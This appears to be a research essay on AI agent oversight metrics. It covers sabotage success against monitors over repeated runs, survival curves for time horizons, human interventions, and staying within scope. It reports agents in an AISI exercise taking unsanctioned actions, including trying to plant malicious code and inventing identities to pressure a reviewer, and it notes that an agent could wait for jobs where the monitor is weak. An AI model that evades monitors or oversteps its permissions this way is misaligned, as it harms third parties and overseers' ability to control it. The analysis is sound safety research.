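Because successes are rare, evaluators can check the apparent ones by hand. Finding successes they wrongly labelled as failures is harder and would require checking a random sample of the other runs. They would also have to use the effects on the computer system, rather than the monitor's description of the run, to confirm whether each side task was completed.

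### Many attempts

A success rate per run does not give the risk from an agent that can try again. Let $u$ be the chance of undetected success in one run and $c$ the chance that the monitor catches the agent. In the remaining runs, the agent fails without anyone noticing. If the overseer stops the agent at the first catch, the chance that it succeeds before then is

$$u + (1-u-c)u + (1-u-c)^2u + \dots = \frac{u}{u+c}$$

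With $u$ at 5 percent and $c$ at 50 percent, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent, however many runs the agent would otherwise have had. If the overseer doesn't respond to catches, 100 independent runs include at least one success with a probability of $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4 percent. The same agent and monitor can produce almost any risk in between:

| Response to catches | Chance of at least one undetected success |
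|---|---|
| Stop the agent at the first catch | 9% |
| Stop it at the third catch | 25% |
| Stop it at the tenth catch | 61% |
| Read the flags only after 20 runs, then stop it | 64% |
| None, over 100 runs | 99.4% |

Reading flags late is about as risky as ignoring the first nine catches. The same problem arises if many copies of an agent work at once, because no one can stop runs that have already finished.

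The catch rate matters as much as the success rate. If $u$ stays at 5 percent but the monitor catches the agent in only 1 percent of runs, the chance of success before the first catch rises from 9 percent to 83 percent. A test that reports only undetected successes would give the same result in both cases.

Responding promptly to catches also makes the safety target far easier to test. Suppose a company plans 10,000 runs and accepts a 1 percent chance of any undetected success. Without a response to catches, the success rate per run can be no higher than about one in a million, which no practical test could establish. If the company stops the agent at the first catch and the monitor catches half of all attempts, the rate can be as high as about one in 200. This figure is for an agent that attempts sabotage in every run. An agent that waits for jobs on which the monitor is weak has a lower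 $c$ when it acts.

False alarms make such a strict response difficult. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, an honest agent gets its first flag after 20 runs on average, so the overseer has to investigate flags before shutting an agent down. If investigators wrongly dismissed half of the genuine catches, $c$ would fall to 25 percent and the risk would rise from 9 to 17 percent. The risk would be higher still if some of the dismissed runs contained completed sabotage.

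The calculation for 100 runs also assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. That is roughly right if each run is a new job drawn at random, but not if the agent keeps trying the same side task. In the extreme case, an agent with a 5 percent average could always succeed on one side task in 20 and always fail on the rest, so repeating a task would not raise its chance of success. One curve in METR's March comparison lets the success rate vary between tasks of the same predicted difficulty. With the variation METR assumed for that curve, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen side task would include at least one success about 69 percent of the time.

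A horizon for repeated attempts therefore depends on how the overseer responds to a catch. If the first catch ends the agent's work, the 50% horizon is the task length at which undetected success and a catch are equally likely in a single run. If catches have no effect and the agent gets 100 independent runs, a success rate of only 0.7 percent per run gives it an even chance of succeeding at least once. If undetected success followed the example agent's curve, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, the success rate would fall to 0.7 percent at a task length of nearly 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

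## Unsupervised operation

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work unsupervised. None of METR's tasks involves back-and-forth with a person, so it would be unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager or only one who works alone.

Suppose an engineer would need four hours for a job, and an agent works on it for 50 minutes. After 20 minutes a colleague steps in to correct a mistake, and after 35 minutes the agent uploads a file to a service it has no permission to use. People could reasonably call any of these durations the agent's autonomy:

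| Duration | In the example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Human time for the task | 4 hours | The task and the person timed |
| Agent's running time | 50 minutes | The speed of the model and its tools |
| Time until a human steps in | 20 minutes | The agent's mistakes and the person's habits |
| Time until an unauthorised act | 35 minutes | The agent's behaviour and what its surroundings allow |

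Running time is a poor measure of ability because it changes with the speed of the software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast as the regular one. Companies can also add up the running time of many agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but that total includes agents running side by side, so it doesn't show how long any of them worked without supervision.

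### A constant rate of failure

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death or a breakdown. The survival function $S(t)$ is the probability that the event has not happened by time $t$. The hazard rate is how often the event happens per unit of time among cases where it has not happened yet.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon $h$ as its half-life:

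$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is what one would expect if a long task were a chain of steps and failing at any step meant failing the task. An agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work would have a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at success rate $p$ is

$$t_p = h \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

so the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. Each additional nine (99.9 percent, 99.99 percent) makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

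Ord checked this against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon of 15 minutes was a quarter of its 59-minute 50% horizon. He considered that close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. Claude Opus 4.6 fits less well. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, so a constant rate would give an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's curve gives 70 minutes, with an upper limit of 170 minutes.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had convinced him by fitting a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

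$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

The hazard rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Estimates of $\kappa$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and were about 0.37 for people.

The choice of curve has little effect on horizons near the 50% level but a large effect at levels further away. These horizons are for an agent whose 50% horizon is 4 hours. The logistic curve uses the slope implied by METR's shared-slope fit, so it is about as steep near 50% as the Weibull curve.

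| Success rate | Constant rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 1 minute |
| 80% | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 20% | 9 hours | 16 hours | 21 hours |
| 5% | 17 hours | 46 hours | 130 hours |

The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve does. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, an even wider gap than in this example. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but his main conclusion is that nobody knows the 99% horizons, because METR's suite is too small to measure them.

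### Whether the risk falls during a run

A success curve can't show that the hazard rate falls during a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can also make the rate seem to fall, as a mix of jobs did for the monitor's catch rate in the earlier example. If the rate really fell, an overseer could check a run closely at the start and relax once it had gone well for an hour, but the curve doesn't justify doing so.

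METR's human baseliners succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6 percent success at 12 hours, but they were still above 20 percent. Ord pointed out in 2025 that this could happen even if each person had a constant failure rate, because the baseliners differed in ability. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. Of the 20 models it analysed from Time Horizon 1.1, 19 have slopes in this range.

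The same study compares repeated runs to test whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to the same total risk as one run of a similar two-hour task. The agent should therefore succeed on both one-hour runs as often as it succeeds on a single two-hour run. If the risk rises during a task, the success rate for both one-hour runs should instead match that of a single run on a task shorter than two hours, and if the risk falls, on a task longer than two hours.

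For Claude Opus 4.6, the matching length is about 1.45 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 1.9. Nine of the ten leading models in Time Horizon 1.1 have intervals entirely below two hours, which points to a rising risk. But when the study uses only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten does. In the main analyses, no model has an interval entirely above two hours, so little evidence remains for a falling risk. The evidence for a rising risk depends on how METR timed its tasks.

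Even the stronger results depend on the assumption that a four-hour task is like a longer one-hour task, which researchers can't test with METR's data. Four-hour tasks may instead contain harder parts. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by running the same task many times to each of several stopping points. Until someone does, an hour of good work is weak grounds for checking a run less.

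### When a person steps in

Agents in METR's tests get no help during a run. In ordinary use, a person may step in, and the observation is then censored, meaning that nobody finds out whether the agent would have failed on its own.

Censoring does little harm if it has nothing to do with how a run is going. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded the first step at which each agent made a claim that ended its part in an episode, and treated agents that had made none by step 20 as censored. The cut-off was the same for every agent. In such cases, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

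$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of runs still going at the start of period $j$, and $d_j$ is the number in which the event happens during that period. A censored run counts toward $n_j$ until it drops out.

People who supervise agents don't stop runs at random. Suppose a company starts 100 two-hour jobs, and 10 fail in the first hour. At the end of that hour, people step in on 40 of the 90 that remain, and 5 of the other 50 fail in the second hour. The estimated success rate without help depends on what one does with the 40:

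| Treatment of the 40 runs | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45% |
| Leave out | 75% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 81% |
| Count as successes | 85% |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the 40 would have failed at the same rate as the other 50. If people stepped in because the work looked wrong, and 30 of the 40 would have failed, the true success rate is 55 percent. Without more information, it could be anywhere from 45 to 85 percent.

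A company could narrow that range by copying the agent's working environment whenever someone steps in, and letting the agent continue without help in the isolated copy. It could also pick some low-stakes jobs at random beforehand and forbid anyone to help with them. Some of those jobs would fail, but which runs reach the end would no longer depend on the supervisors' judgement.

### How much help agents get at work

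OpenAI has published data on interventions by task length, which is rare. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from its own researchers, and excluded uncertain outcomes. It then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. In the six months to July 2026, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

This agrees with OpenAI's estimate that agents working autonomously succeed on 35 percent of tasks of that length. If both figures cover the same tasks, more than another 35 percent succeeded with help. Counting every finished task as evidence of autonomy would then at least double the apparent rate of autonomous success.

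OpenAI's autonomous success rates also allow a rough estimate of a time horizon, though OpenAI did not make this estimate itself. Fitting METR's formula to success rates of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The calculation places each group at its midpoint on a log scale, and the 80% figure extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Still, the estimate supports one of Naam's arguments against a sudden takeoff in AI research in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the argument as a claim that, on OpenAI's data, AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process.

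These rates may understate what the agents could do alone, because people also step in on runs that would have succeeded. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, its programming agent. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7 percent, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7 percent, the user wanted to take the next step, such as testing, themselves.

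Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it did so over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches (35 percent of stops), while 12 percent of stops were to request missing passwords or access. An agent that needs a password can't continue unsupervised, even though it hasn't failed at the task.

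### Trust and ability

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The duration rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic infers that model ability alone doesn't explain the rise, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. The duration later fell as the number of users doubled, so a change in who uses an agent can also affect it.

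People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 did so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every action. The time to intervention would therefore differ between novices and experts, even with the same agent on the same job.

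Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence comes from its own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also notes that METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of nearly 5 hours, whereas only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes, though it warns that the numbers aren't directly comparable. The comparison adds little to the case, because the horizon is measured in human working time and the turns in the agent's running time. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of running time is three and a half hours of human work, and most of the gap disappears.

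### Staying within scope

An agent can do a job well and still take actions that nobody allowed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

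The agents took these actions to solve the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits, but some agents exceeded those limits even with correct instructions. A script that checked only for the solution would pass a run that solved the exercise by exceeding the limits, so task completion and staying within scope need separate labels.

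Models overstepped in 8 percent of runs overall, but the rate varied widely between them. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 percent), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so any interval that assumes independent runs would be too narrow.

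A rate per run isn't a time horizon, because it doesn't account for how long the runs lasted. Suppose the hazard rate were constant and every run lasted equally long. A rate of 10 runs in 122 would then mean a 50 percent chance of an unsanctioned act after about eight run-lengths. That would be about 8 hours if each run lasted one hour, and 81 hours if each lasted ten. An overseer who tolerates only a 1 percent chance would have to stop after about 7 minutes in the first case and 70 minutes in the second.

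To turn such results into a horizon, evaluators would need to review every run and record when the first unsanctioned act occurred, how long the run lasted and why it ended. They would also need many kinds of task with a wide range of human completion times, and a separate curve for each model. Runs that people cut short would count as censored, including any still going when AISI shut down the evaluation within an hour of discovering the problem.

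Finishing the job also limits the risk, because the agent can overstep only while it is running. If a model commits one unsanctioned act per 100 hours, it will overstep in about 10 percent of jobs if each takes ten hours, and in about 1 percent if each takes one hour. A faster model could therefore look better behaved per job even if its hourly rate were the same.

The time a task takes a human may be the wrong axis. AISI sees good reason to think that models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. If so, a ten-minute task that an agent can't solve could be more dangerous than a ten-hour task that it can. Evaluators could test this by including both solvable and unsolvable tasks at every length. The results would still only show how an agent tends to behave in the tested setting, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

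### What a horizon for unaided work would measure

For unaided work, though, most of METR's procedure can stay as it is, including the curve and the formulas, because success doesn't depend on a monitor trying to catch the agent. An ordinary time horizon already measures unaided completion of self-contained tasks with clear instructions. Evaluators could add vaguer tasks and count a run as a success only if a reviewer accepts the work, nobody intervened and the agent stayed within its permissions.

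METR's own objection is that a longer horizon may not proportionally reduce the hours staff spend on a job, which is what matters to a company that wants to save labour. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. For example, if an agent on a four-hour job once needed four interventions of 10 minutes each, and its successor needs two of 30 minutes, the number of interventions has halved but the time people spend on them has risen from 40 minutes to an hour.

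METR presents this as an expectation, not a measurement, and the published usage data can't confirm or refute it. The drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's staff would save no time if the average intervention took 64 percent longer, and Anthropic doesn't report how long interventions took. Measuring the labour properly would mean recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves on jobs of each length. METR suggests taking those times from programming tool logs or screen recordings.
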